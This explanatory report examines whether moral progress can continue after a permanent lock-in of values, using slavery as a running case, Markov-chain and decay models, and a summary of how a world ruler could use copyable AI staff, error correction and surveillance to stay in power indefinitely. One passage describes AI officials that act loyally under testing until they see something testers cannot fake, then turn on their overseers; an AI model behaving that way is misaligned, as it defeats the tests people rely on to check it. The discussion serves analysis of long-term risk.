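# Whether moral progress can continue after an irreversible lock-in

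## What lock-in and moral progress mean

In writing about the long-term future, lock-in is the point at which some important feature of civilisation, such as the values of the people who run it, becomes permanent or nearly permanent. Moral progress is improvement in what people believe about right and wrong, or in how they act. The two seem incompatible, and philosophers who worry about lock-in do so partly because it might end moral progress.

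In 1750, slavery was legal in much of the world, and few people in power saw it as a wrong they ought to end. Suppose one ruler with the ordinary opinions of that year had gained control of the whole world and never died. Could people still have come to see slavery as wrong? And if they had, could anyone have ended it? The same questions apply to a ruler who takes control in this century, and to the wrongs people now accept without much thought. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Long Reflection* (2020), counts the treatment of billions of animals in the meat industry among the injustices that remain.

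No ruler has ever held power on those terms. Some writers take the possibility seriously because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. AI systems do not age and their operators can copy them, so an AGI ruler, or a human who governed through many AGI systems, might stay in power indefinitely. Whole-brain emulation, running a working copy of a person's brain on a computer, might let a human mind rule indefinitely too.

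The other half of the supposition is control of the whole world. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that stayed almost out of sight, and it may have great variety inside it. Today, a badly run state may lose ground to its rivals, its people may emigrate, and its reformers can look to a better society next door. Bostrom points out that none of this could happen under a bad singleton, because there would be no other society outside it.

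### Three definitions of lock-in

In *The precipice* (2020), Ord describes lock-in as happening when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". He uses the idea to classify catastrophes. Humanity loses its potential when it gets locked into a bad set of futures, which might contain no humans, no civilisation, or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he called one version of this a world in chains, in which a totalitarian regime rises to global power and humanity may never get out.

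Read strictly, this definition nearly settles whether moral progress can continue after lock-in. If slavery were one of the key aspects, ending it would be almost impossible. The remaining questions would be which aspects are key and how close to impossible it is to change them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) object in *AGI and Lock-in* that a definition of lock-in based on ability has to specify who counts as having which options. This gets difficult once a society contains beings designed to dislike certain changes. Suppose a ruler in 1750 had a police force of AI systems designed to want slavery to continue. They are strong enough to end it in an afternoon, but it is unclear whether they are "able" to.

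Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore define lock-in by uncertainty. A feature of the long-term future becomes locked in at a certain time if two things hold:

- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after it, the uncertainty is much smaller, so that far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability.

The probabilities are roughly those an observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still being unable to predict things like the weather or the genes of people not yet born. Human extinction is a lock-in event on this definition. So is the moment when independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible, even though no one rules anyone else.

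They give most attention to global value lock-in. Before it, powerful actors might end up with many different values. After it, every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt a value from outside it. The condition must last at least millions of years, though not necessarily forever, and make a substantial difference to how valuable the future is. The definition mentions only powerful actors, so the lock-in could continue even if everyone else came to detest slavery.

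Lock-in, in this sense, can include moral progress. It narrows the range of possible outcomes, but the outcome that remains may be very different from the present. If the well-informed observer could tell that our ruler was the sort of person who would give up slavery after four centuries of thought, the ruler's rise to power locked in abolition.

An institution can also be stable against everything except a few chosen sources of change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give democratic voting and moral reflection as examples, and think it plausible that this kind of stability would be good. Their definition leaves out a distinction that is important for moral progress. They concede that it does not separate a rash decision to fix somebody's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that has already reflected a great deal and would still listen to a new argument.

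The third definition comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. In 2022 he compared history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools and becomes much harder to change (quoted at the start of Schliesser 2022, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*). He later preferred a different idea, which he set out in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. There he looks for effects that meet three conditions: they could easily have failed to occur if history had gone another way, they last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and they change how good we expect the future to be, even the very distant future.

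MacAskill decides against defining lock-in as a state that society cannot escape, because that definition would exclude some of what he regards as the central cases. In these cases, people with power keep shaping society in the same way indefinitely. They could change their views and alter the society, but they won't. The ruler of 1750, for example, could end slavery by decree on any day but never does. The definition would not count this as lock-in, even though the enslaved live and die exactly as they would under a ruler who had no power to free them.

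MacAskill also criticises the simpler definition of lock-in as a state that very probably persists. A society might get stuck in a cycle of boom and bust without ever settling into one state. Or it might matter enormously whether the United States or China emerged from the development of superintelligence as the dominant power, even if either country's system of government later changed beyond recognition. He thinks the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* is the best available, and reads it as describing a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp line at which lock-in begins. His personal estimate, which is not based on a model, is that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. On that estimate, most of the variance would remain, so the future would not be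 fixed.

Whether moral progress can continue after lock-in depends partly on how lock-in is defined. If it means that change is almost impossible, progress can continue only in areas the lock-in doesn't affect. If it means a sharp fall in uncertainty, progress may continue if it is among the few outcomes still likely. If it means path-dependence, the question is how strongly early events affect later moral views, which is a matter of degree. The most important distinction is whether a ruler cannot act or will not act. The question is settled if the ruler cannot act, but otherwise the answer depends on a forecast of what that ruler will decide, which can be wrong.

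The uncertainty-based definition is the most useful of these for the evidence that follows, because it covers both kinds of ruler. This report therefore uses "lock-in" to mean an event after which some important feature of the long-term future has far fewer likely outcomes than before. It uses "inescapable state" for the stricter notion of a state that the world can never leave once it gets there. A closed set of states is less strict, because the world can still move between states in the set but cannot leave the set.

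### Moral change and moral progress

Moral change is a neutral term for any lasting change in the moral beliefs or practices of a society or its rulers. The philosopher Federico Bina explains that historians and social scientists can describe how a society's norms, feelings and institutions shifted without judging the result. Calling the shift moral progress is a judgement that requires some standard of what counts as better.

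Philosophers disagree about the standard for moral progress. Peter Singer's standard is whether moral concern extends to a wider circle of beings. Bina holds that the fundamental value is agency, people's power to decide and act for themselves, and that gains in equality or well-being matter because and insofar as they increase it. In *Moral progress* (2021), a survey of the field, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues favour using several measures at once. They also note that some cultural relativists think it makes no sense to compare the morality of different societies. If those relativists are right, we can ask only whether morality can keep changing after a lock-in, not whether it can improve.

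The abolition of slavery counts as moral progress by almost any standard, since it extended moral concern to more people, relieved a great deal of misery and gave people back control over their lives. This may be why philosophers cite it so often. Albersmeier's *The Concept of Moral Progress* (2022) calls abolition in Britain and the United States the most commonly cited example, and says that abolition elsewhere often goes unmentioned. Other cases would count as progress by some standards but not others. Suppose a ruler created a population designed to be comfortable and to approve of its ruler. This might count as great progress if measured by happiness, but probably as none by Bina's standard.

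Buchanan and Powell (2018), in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, describe moral progress as improvement on the status quo and think it a mistake to measure it against some ideal final condition. Progress also does not have to be permanent. Albersmeier argues that an improvement must last for some time before anyone can identify it as progress, but that a later reversal does not cancel it. If our ruler's subjects turned against slavery for two generations and the ruler then stamped the movement out, there would have been progress followed by regress. We still have good reason to want progress that lasts, and some forms of lock-in might help. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, for example, mention making basic human rights secure for a very long time.

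Accounts of moral progress also differ on whether the cause of an improvement matters. Sauer and colleagues distinguish a broad conception, which counts any morally desirable change as moral progress, from narrow ones, which exclude some desirable changes. In their example, a terrible tyrant dies of cancer. This is moral progress on the broad conception, but only good luck on a narrow conception that requires people to exercise moral powers such as moral reasoning and moral motivation.

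Buchanan and Powell's book is less strict about motives than the narrow view that Sauer and colleagues attribute to them. It excludes improvements in which human motives play no part, but allows that a change made from self-interest may count as moral progress. It reserves the "robust" sense of the term for changes that involve the moral powers. One of its cases is the Roman emperor Caracalla, who in 212 extended citizenship to all free adult men in Roman territory, possibly just to calm unrest or collect more tax. An undying ruler might free the slaves for similarly self-interested reasons. The people freed would have little cause to complain about the motive, but they could lose their freedom if the ruler's interests changed.

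The abolition of slavery seems to have had mixed causes. Some historians think economic self-interest contributed to the British and American movements. Buchanan and Powell accept that it may have played a role, but they note that abolitionists made moral appeals against strong self-interested opposition, and they think these appeals partly explain the movements' success.

Albersmeier takes from the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams a further distinction that matters under a permanent ruler, between progress in belief and progress in practice. People can condemn slavery for decades while the law still protects it, and a government can ban it even though many citizens see nothing wrong with it.

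The other distinction concerns whose progress it is. Albersmeier starts with individuals, because beliefs and responsibility are easiest to attribute to them. Buchanan and Powell are interested in individuals mainly when enough of them change to move a whole society. That is reasonable for the societies they have in mind, where people who share a view tend to get what they want eventually if there are enough of them, through votes, through pressure or by taking office. A permanent ruler could prevent that. We would then have to ask about the progress of subjects and rulers separately, as the case of slavery shows.

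| | Progress in belief | Progress in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | They come to think slavery wrong | They free the people they hold and refuse to trade in others |
| Ruler | The ruler comes to think slavery wrong | The ruler outlaws slavery and enforces the ban |

Each entry in the table is a kind of moral progress, and a world could have one kind without the others. Subjects might reach the right view but have no means of acting on it. The ruler might also reach it but keep slavery because abolition would be inconvenient. The definition of global value lock-in directly concerns only the ruler's beliefs, so evidence that ordinary people keep changing their minds would not show that a locked-in world could end slavery. Nor would a ruler necessarily hold the same views throughout a regime, even if there were evidence that the regime could last a million years. Some philosophers expect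 moral convergence, the tendency of different minds to arrive at similar values after enough reflection. If they are right, a very long reign might lead the ruler to the right view.

A world like this one raises three separate questions. The first is whether lock-in is possible, given that every regime so far has ended and every ruler has died. The second is what it would make permanent, which could be the person in charge, the form of government, a particular list of values, or a procedure for revising values. The third is who could still recognize a wrong they had accepted and have the power to end it.

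## What mathematical models say about states that cannot be left

Whether lock-in is possible is partly a mathematical question. Suppose a world changes partly at random and can enter certain conditions but never leave them. We can ask how likely the world is to end up in one of them, and how much can still change afterwards, before we know what would keep it there.

Mathematicians often study problems like this with a Markov chain. It consists of a list of states and the probabilities of moving from each state to each of the others, or of staying put, at the next step. These probabilities depend only on the present state, not on earlier ones. In snakes and ladders, for example, a player's next square depends only on the current square and the roll of the die.

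An absorbing state is a closed set with one member. The final square in snakes and ladders is an example, since a counter that reaches it never moves again. An inescapable state of the world would be absorbing in the same way.

### Moral progress inside a closed set

A simple model has five possible states for slavery. Two describe an open world, where rival powers compete and slavery is either legal or abolished. In the other three, an undying ruler controls everything and will consider only chattel slavery, serfdom (which ties people to an estate) or forced labour for a fixed term. The table gives illustrative chances of moving from this year's state, on the left, to next year's state, along the top.

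| | Open, slavery legal | Open, slavery abolished | Locked, chattel slavery | Locked, serfdom | Locked, fixed terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, slavery legal | 94% | 5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Open, slavery abolished | 2% | 97% | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Locked, chattel slavery | 0 | 0 | 98% | 2% | 0 |
| Locked, serfdom | 0 | 0 | 1% | 97% | 2% |
| Locked, fixed terms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 99% |

The three locked states form a closed set, because the chance of moving from any of them to an open state is zero. But none of the three is absorbing. A world that enters the set with chattel slavery takes 125 years on average to reach fixed terms, which would be a real improvement for the people concerned. It will never reach abolition, which is outside the set, even if it had abolished slavery before the ruler took over.

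The improvement is not secure either, because the ruler sometimes goes back to a harsher arrangement. In the long run, this world spends about 57% of its years with fixed terms, 29% with serfdom and 14% with chattel slavery. After about three centuries, the ruler's starting arrangement makes hardly any difference. If we changed one number so that the ruler never went back from fixed terms to serfdom, fixed terms would become an absorbing state, which the world would be certain to reach eventually and never leave. The same mathematics can therefore also describe irreversible progress.

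In this example, the list of states the ruler will consider limits moral progress. If abolition were on the list, with some fixed chance of moving to it from serfdom or fixed terms, the world would eventually abolish slavery, though the ruler might later bring slavery back.

The example also leaves out memory. A ruler who has heard the case against slavery a thousand times has the same probabilities as one who has never heard it. We can fix this by dividing the states more finely, so that serfdom under a ruler who knows the arguments is a different state from serfdom under one who doesn't. But this creates many more states, which makes it much harder to be sure that no path leads out of the set.

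### Whether a drifting world must end in lock-in

In the five-state world, the chance of lock-in is 1% a year from either open state, so the probability that the world is still open after *n* years is 0.99 to the power *n*. The probability of lock-in is therefore about 63% after 100 years and over 99.99% after 1,000 years. A smaller yearly chance would delay lock-in, but the world will still lock in eventually if the chance stays above some fixed level above zero and nothing can reverse a lock-in.

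Brian Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* gives an informal version of this argument. He defines goal preservation as a civilisation stopping its goals from drifting, except perhaps in ways it approves of given those goals. He compares it to a hole on a golf course, where a ball that rolls around at random for long enough might drop in and stay. Civilisation could end up with stable goals simply because stability, unlike drift, lasts. Tomasik adds that the ball may never fall in, or that something may easily knock it out again.

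Human values might keep drifting without ever reaching a state they cannot leave. Life on Earth is a reason to think so. If every system that could get stuck eventually did, we might expect the mix of plants and animals to have settled long ago into a fixed balance or a repeating cycle. After billions of years of evolution it has done neither, although some species have changed very little over long periods.

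MacAskill argues in his essay for Forethought that constant change in the past doesn't show that change will continue. For example, a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles in a slot.

The ball settles because friction slows it down, whereas evolution continues because mutation, competition and changes in the environment keep upsetting any balance. The disagreement is therefore about whether the things that upset human societies will run out. MacAskill thinks several of them could, because rulers might not die, a dominant power might have no rivals, and a civilisation that had already made every discovery would face no upheaval from new technology. Tomasik cites the economist Robin Hanson, who expects competition to keep shifting values even among AI systems designed to protect theirs. Hanson's argument is good if rivals remain, but much weaker if one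 ruler has defeated them all.

The argument for eventual lock-in also assumes that the yearly chance of lock-in doesn't shrink too fast. Suppose it starts at 1% but falls by 2% of its current value each year, perhaps because people get better at preventing takeovers. The world then has only about a 39% chance of ever locking in, however long civilisation lasts. In general, lock-in is certain if the yearly chances add up to infinity, and uncertain if they add up to a finite number.

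The argument also assumes that a locked world can never escape. If it had even a 0.1% chance of escaping each year, it would be locked about 91% of the time in the long run, but each locked period would end, after 1,000 years on average. Moral progress could start again between these periods.

The same arithmetic can count against lock-in, since any fixed chance of escape per period makes escape certain in the end. Tomasik quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky making a similar point about AI systems that rewrite themselves. If a system doesn't prove that each change is correct, every change carries its own independent chance of failure, and over a billion changes something is practically guaranteed to go wrong. For even odds of making a billion changes without an error, the failure rate would have to be about seven in ten billion per change. Tomasik leans towards thinking that preserving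 goals is hard, but allows that clever solutions may exist.

People who expect lock-in must therefore assume that the chance of entering a locked-in state does not fall toward zero, and that the chance of leaving it is zero or falls fast enough. Expecting endless drift instead requires assuming that something will keep disturbing the world, whatever its rulers do to prevent it.

Endless drift would not guarantee moral progress either. Tomasik imagines a small mammal, 50 million years ago, noticing that tails had been getting longer and concluding that they would always keep growing. He thinks the recent trend towards less cruelty and wider moral concern may be just as temporary. Even if civilisation eventually fixes its values, he expects them to drift so much first that they might be almost completely alien to us.

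There may also be more than one closed set. *AGI and Lock-in* lists five claims that people might make about the long-run future, and we can translate each into these terms:

- Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years. Extinction is then an absorbing state, and the world is heading for it.
- Darwinian pressures will push intelligent life towards maximum reproduction. There is one closed set, and moral concern survives in it only if it helps reproduction.
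- Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some higher goal. There is again one closed set, but this time entering it could be the completion of moral progress.
- Nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the next 1,000 years. There is no closed set small enough to tell us much.
- People could stabilise society in many different forms. There are many sets that are closed, or very nearly so, and early events determine which one the world enters.

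Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend the last of these, but only as a claim about what is feasible. They consider permanent unpredictability unlikely, but think someone could reasonably argue for any of the first three outcomes.

### States that are merely very hard to leave

Closed sets may not exist in reality, at least while there is anyone around to have values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that a more powerful alien civilisation could overthrow even a dominant institution run by AI, and that usable resources will eventually run out. Even human extinction might not be absorbing if we count civilisations built by other species. Humans would be very unlikely to evolve again, but MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, it is more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation.

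*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) offers a more realistic concept, the persistent state. Longtermism holds that we should be particularly concerned with how the far future goes, and its critics often object that the effects of anything we do now will wash out over time. Greaves and MacAskill reply by describing, in abstract terms, how some effects could last. A persistent state is a subset of all the fine-grained states the world could be in at a single moment, such that once the world is inside the subset, the expected time before it leaves is extremely long. Suppose the world might soon settle into either of two such subsets, one much better than the other. If people can change the probability that it settles into the better one, the effect will not wash out quickly.

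In an earlier draft, Greaves and MacAskill used the term "attractor states" instead of "persistent states". In mathematics, a system tends towards an attractor from many starting points, whereas a persistent state only has to be hard to leave. A dictatorship might be persistent even if the world had no tendency towards it and reached it through one unlucky war.

One of their examples of a persistent state is the existence of humanity, which they expect to last a very long time. All the moral change in history, including the abolition of slavery, happened while humanity existed. We can therefore infer little about moral progress from persistence alone, because a persistent state can be broad enough to include almost any moral view. Their narrower examples are futures in which a superintelligent AI holds power. An authoritarian leader might, for instance, pass control to an AI system built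 to share his ideology. The value of the future would then depend largely on that system's goals, and there would be much less room for moral change unless those goals allowed it.

The definition also uses the expected time spent in a state, which is an average. Suppose a new world government had a 99% chance of collapsing within a decade and a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. Its expected duration would be about ten million years, so it could count as a persistent state even though it would almost certainly collapse within a decade.

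### How long a moral change lasts

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models how quickly a long-lasting difference fades. Suppose campaigners get slavery banned everywhere. Tarsney's model includes what he calls exogenous nullifying events, after which it no longer matters whether the campaigners succeeded. A negative event might be a conquest that brings slavery back, and a positive one might be a later revolution that would have ended slavery even if the campaign had failed.

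If these events arrive at a constant combined rate of *r* per year, the probability that none has happened by year *t* is e^(−*rt*). For a civilisation that stays on Earth and neither grows nor shrinks, Tarsney gives the expected value of an action as:

*p* × *v* × ∫ e^(−*rt*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to the end of civilisation

Here *p* is the amount by which the action raises the probability of being in S at the start, and *v* is how much better S is than its opposite, per year. Tarsney sets the start at 1,000 years from now, the point after which he assumes we can no longer make detailed forecasts. If civilisation lasts long enough, the integral is almost exactly 1/*r*, so the difference the action makes lasts 1/*r* years on average.

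We can also express the rate as a half-life, the time by which there is an even chance that some event has wiped out the difference. This is about 0.693 divided by *r*. At 1% per year, the half-life is about 69 years. At one in 10,000 per year, it is about 6,900 years, longer than recorded history. At one in a million, it is about 693,000 years, more than three times the age of our species, taken as 200,000 years. Small differences in the yearly rate can therefore greatly change how long a reform is likely to last.

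As an example, Tarsney compares spending $1 million on reducing extinction risk with spending it on public health, using assumptions deliberately unfavourable to longtermism. Reducing extinction risk comes out ahead only if *r* is below about 1.2 in 100 million per year. In a second version, where civilisation spreads to other stars and the amount at stake grows roughly with the cube of time, the threshold rises to about 1.35 in 10,000, which is much easier to meet. Tarsney reports results for a wide range of *r* rather than trying to settle its true value.

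Tarsney notes that the model could also apply to attempts to improve moral values or political institutions. The rate is probably higher for these than for extinction, because later generations can repeal a law or change their minds. A lock-in would lower the rate. For example, the abolitionist revolution might never happen under a ruler who was committed to slavery and safe from revolt.

When assessing moral progress, though, it helps to separate the two kinds of event that Tarsney adds together. Suppose that revolutions that end slavery come once every 1,000 years on average, and conquests that restore it come once every 10,000. The combined half-life is about 630 years, so the effect of any particular campaign fades quite soon. But slavery would be illegal about 91% of the time in the long run, so the world's moral prospects are good even though people in it have little power to shape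 the distant future.

Tarsney points out that an action makes a lasting difference only when the world would tend to stay in the better state after success and stay in the worse state after failure. If people would have abolished slavery within a century anyway, abolishing it now makes only a century's difference. This is awkward for longtermist reformers, because their efforts have the most lasting effects just before a possible lock-in, when failure would leave the fewest chances to try again.

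Tarsney also mentions a case in which an early improvement is never lost on average, even though the society doesn't stay at any particular level. The quality of its moral values takes a random walk, going up or down one step with equal probability in each period, so raising it by one step today raises its expected position by one step at every future date. This holds only if the walk has no upper or lower limit. In the five-state world, the ruler's range has both limits, and the benefit of starting one step higher disappears within a few centuries.

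### Lock-in escape velocity

Tarsney assumes a constant rate of disruption, partly for simplicity and partly because this assumption is unfavourable to longtermism. MacAskill describes how the rate might fall. Suppose the leaders of a new world government can be fairly sure of staying in power for only 10 years. They might use those years to make it very likely that they stay for another 20, and use the 20 to secure another 40. They would then have reached what he calls lock-in escape velocity. Almost any goal gives them a reason to continue, since power helps them protect whatever they value.

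On this account, the point of no return could come long before anyone had the technology for a permanent lock-in. What is locked in could also grow over time. A government might at first secure only its own position and start locking in particular laws later, or the world might agree on a few minimal moral norms that gradually led to more.

How well this works depends on how the risk of failure changes. Suppose that the first period lasts 10 years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the ruler has a 5% chance of losing power in each. These numbers are only illustrative, as nobody has measured them. The probability of surviving *n* periods is 0.95 to the power *n*, which falls below half after 14 periods. Fourteen periods of 10 years would last 140 years, but with doubling they last about 164,000 years. The probability of survival keeps falling towards zero, but so slowly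 that it is still about a quarter after a billion years. If we ignore the physical limits on civilisation, the ruler's expected time in power is infinite, even though the ruler is certain to lose power eventually.

A constant 5% risk per period is a strong assumption because the periods get longer. The fourteenth lasts 81,920 years, so to keep the risk at 5%, the ruler must have cut the yearly risk from about one in 200 to about one in 1.6 million. If the ruler were equally vulnerable every year, the risk per period would rise as the periods lengthened.

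Now suppose that the risk also halves each time, from 5% to 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. The risks add up to only 10%, and the ruler has about a 90% chance of surviving forever. The ruler is certain to fall eventually if the risks add up to infinity, but may survive forever if they add up to a finite number. The same condition decided whether a world must eventually lock in.

In this second case, the ruler has a total chance of failure of just under 10%, and about 8.5 percentage points of that fall within the first 70 years, roughly one human lifetime. Anyone hoping to remove the ruler would have their best chance during that period.

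After that, moral progress would depend mostly on the ruler. The calculation covers how long someone keeps power, not what they come to believe. A perfectly secure ruler could still decide to abolish slavery, and a regime that fell might give way to a worse one. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the survival of a particular person or regime. But his argument requires the ruler to keep finding ways to reduce the danger, and no human ruler has managed that for long.

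## How copyable AI systems could keep the same rulers in power

Human rulers depend on other people to command the army, run the power stations and guard the palace, and these people have their own ambitions and grow old. *AGI and Lock-in* explains how a ruler with AGI could do without them.

The argument begins with a ruler who already dominates the world, both militarily and economically, and wants to stay in control. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say little about how anyone would reach that position, although the world's major powers could create such a ruler by agreement. They ask whether the ruler could then hold on for millions of years. We can divide their answer into six steps:

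1. Store the ruler's mind, or a very detailed record of the ruler's values.
2. Protect the stored data with error correction and distant copies.
3. Staff the state with AI systems that share the ruler's goals.
4. In hard cases, restore the original mind from storage and ask it what to do.
5. Use majority votes to cancel out random drift.
6. Watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from emerging.

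None of this requires superintelligence. AI about as capable as a person would be enough, provided there was plenty of it.

### Storing a mind

*AGI and Lock-in* mentions the Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten, who stopped the worship of every god except Aten and tried to erase the other gods' names. He called one of his monuments "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, the old religion gradually returned and Egyptians demolished much of what he had built.

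Writing preserves more than monuments do, but readers can't put new questions to the writers. We can't find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about the dilemmas that modern technology creates, because they didn't record enough of their views. Similarly, the laws of 1750 included many rules about slaves on plantations, but none about whether anyone may own a digital mind.

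If whole-brain emulation works, officials could store a copy of the ruler's mind and consult it on questions the ruler never considered. If it doesn't, an AI system could question the ruler at length about borderline cases and store a huge amount of data for predicting the ruler's other opinions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this would work for many aims, from a ban on certain weapons to reverence for a particular religion. It would not work for every value, because some are opposed to lock-in itself.

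### The arithmetic of error correction

Stored data goes wrong occasionally, for example when a cosmic ray changes a bit (a single 0 or 1) in a computer's memory. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of each bit and go with the majority. Suppose that each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, and the probability of that is:

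3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

With three copies, the probability that the majority is wrong is about 3 in a million. With five it falls to about 1 in 100 million, and with seven to about 35 in a trillion, so each extra pair cuts the probability by a factor of roughly 300. A person or machine also has to compare the copies regularly and repair any that differ, because otherwise errors would build up until the majority was wrong.

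In reply to a reader, Finnveden calculated how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years. The calculation uses the failure rate of ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 in 100 billion per bit per day, and assumes that the computer resets every bit to the majority value among its copies once a day. With three copies of each bit, there would still be about two million errors, but five copies would reduce the chance of even one error to about 1 in 10,000.

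He then allowed for accidents that destroy a whole site. If the ruler keeps the data at five sites, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, and repairs every failure within a day, the chance of losing all five at once during the billion years is about 0.04%. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes 25 times the original storage. Storing one ruler's mind this way would take few resources, though storing everything a civilisation knows would take a lot.

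The same method works for calculations. Several machines carry out each step, and the next step uses the most common result. The number of machines needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs about twice as many machines per step as one with a million.

These figures depend on the copies failing independently. If there were also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single fault corrupted all three copies, the majority would be wrong about 103 times in a million instead of 3, and adding a hundred more copies would hardly help. Keeping copies at distant sites protects against earthquakes and meteorites, but not against a design fault that every site shares.

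Error correction also protects only stored information, not judgement in new situations. It can keep the ruler's mind the same for a million years and ensure that the computer runs it correctly, but the mind may still reach different conclusions when it learns something new. If a digital mind asked the ruler of 1750 for its freedom, the ruler might hesitate and then start to wonder about the human slaves as well, even though no bit had been corrupted.

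### Loyal staff and restored originals

A human official may want status, money or survival, regardless of the ruler's goals. An AI official that fully shared those goals would have no reason to join a coup. It might still make mistakes, but *AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes accidental mistakes from actions a system chooses because they would damage the regime. A state with copies of everything important can survive many accidents.

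Building such officials requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and which remains unsolved. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant ruler would need to solve only an easier version. The ruler could ban everyone else's AI systems, and so could use loyal ones even if they were slow and very expensive to check. The systems might not even have to share the ruler's values exactly. A ruler who would otherwise leave power to a long line of human heirs, each a little different from the last, might prefer an AI successor that mostly shared those values and never had to hand over power.

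Officials could test these systems in simulated crises, such as a fake coup that needs their help. A system no cleverer than its testers probably can't spot a flaw in the simulation that they would miss. But it might behave loyally until it saw something no tester can fake, such as the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factor yet, and then turn against the ruler. The proposed remedies are to supervise a system closely whenever it meets something unprecedented, and to inspect its internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

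Even a loyal system has to learn about the world, and learning might change its goals. The state could regularly reset systems that do short, routine jobs. If a job needs long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the system that does it. They might not understand all its decisions, but they could probably stop a disastrous one.

For the most important decisions, officials could start a fresh copy of the original mind, brief it and ask for a ruling. The ruling might depend on how they explained the situation, so they could brief several copies differently and have them discuss the decision.

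Restoring a ruler from an old copy would make things difficult for reformers. A ruler who had lived through three centuries of argument about slavery might slowly have come to doubt that it was justified. A copy restored from 1750 would have heard none of those arguments, so the reformers would have to start again after each restoration.

Voting corrects random drift. If nine systems each have an independent 10% chance of having drifted on some question, the majority is wrong less than once in 1,000 votes. But if the case against slavery convinces eight of the nine, they will vote to abolish it. Repeated voting therefore removes random changes and leaves those caused by good arguments, unless the ruler keeps those arguments away from the systems. It also leaves changes caused by bad but persuasive arguments, because copies of one mind have the same blind spots.

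### Watching everyone else

The ruler would have to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power of similar strength, or leaving to settle parts of space that the ruler doesn't control. The most thorough method would be to have an AI system watch each person all the time.

In 2022, renting eight advanced AI chips cost about $10 an hour. *AGI and Lock-in* estimates that these chips probably match or exceed the computing power of a human brain. At that price, constant surveillance would cost about $88,000 per person per year, or around $700 trillion for eight billion people, which is several times what the world economy produces.

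But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At the slowest rate, the cost of watching each person would be about $2,400 a year after two decades. At the fastest, it would be under $300 after one. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also expect AGI to make computing cheaper and society much richer, and they doubt that a dominant ruler would need to watch everybody so closely. They are less sure about cybersecurity, since a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to a kind of hacking that a decentralised one would survive.

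Natural disasters could still end such a regime. Ord estimates the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that rate continued, there would be about a 63% chance of such a catastrophe within a million years, so a regime would have to be much hardier than humanity is today to expect to last that long. An AI state might be that hardy, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten humans mainly through dust that could block out the sun and kill our crops, and AI systems could run on nuclear power. To outlast the Earth itself, the regime would have to spread to other solar systems.

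### What used to bring rulers down

If all the steps worked, they would remove most of the causes that have ended regimes in the past.

| Cause | Past example | What would remove it | What might remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing and death | Akhenaten's religion faded after he died | A ruler who can move to new hardware and has copies elsewhere | The ruler could choose to step down |
| Disloyal supporters | Soldiers join a coup, or stand by and let it happen | AI staff who share the ruler's goals | Failures of alignment |
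| Popular rebellion | A revolution succeeds although the army stays loyal | AI surveillance and overwhelming force | Elections, if the ruler allows them |
| Foreign powers | The Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire | Control of the whole world | Alien civilisations |
| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A lead too large for any invention to overturn | Inventions that bring the ruler's own aims into conflict |

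Foreign countries can weaken a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet Communist Party members lost faith in their system partly because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously richer and happier. Foreign pressure has also helped moral reform, as when Britain used its navy against the Atlantic slave trade in the nineteenth century. A ruler of the whole world would face no such comparison or pressure from abroad.

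New technology could still force a ruler with several aims to choose between them. Suppose the ruler wanted to stay in power but also to leave people free to think and invent as they liked. If an invention led most of the population to want a different government, the ruler would have to give up one of these aims. Slavery might end this way if the ruler cared enough about people's freedom to give up power.

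Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), adds two causes of change. One is disorder, since even a powerful government can't see or control most of what happens in its territory. The other is that most governments today want to improve people's lives, and so don't want everything to stay as it is. As technology advanced, there might be less left to improve, and more governments might be content to lock things in place. A government could also mistakenly stop looking for moral improvements because it no longer saw anything wrong.

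### Stalin in every office

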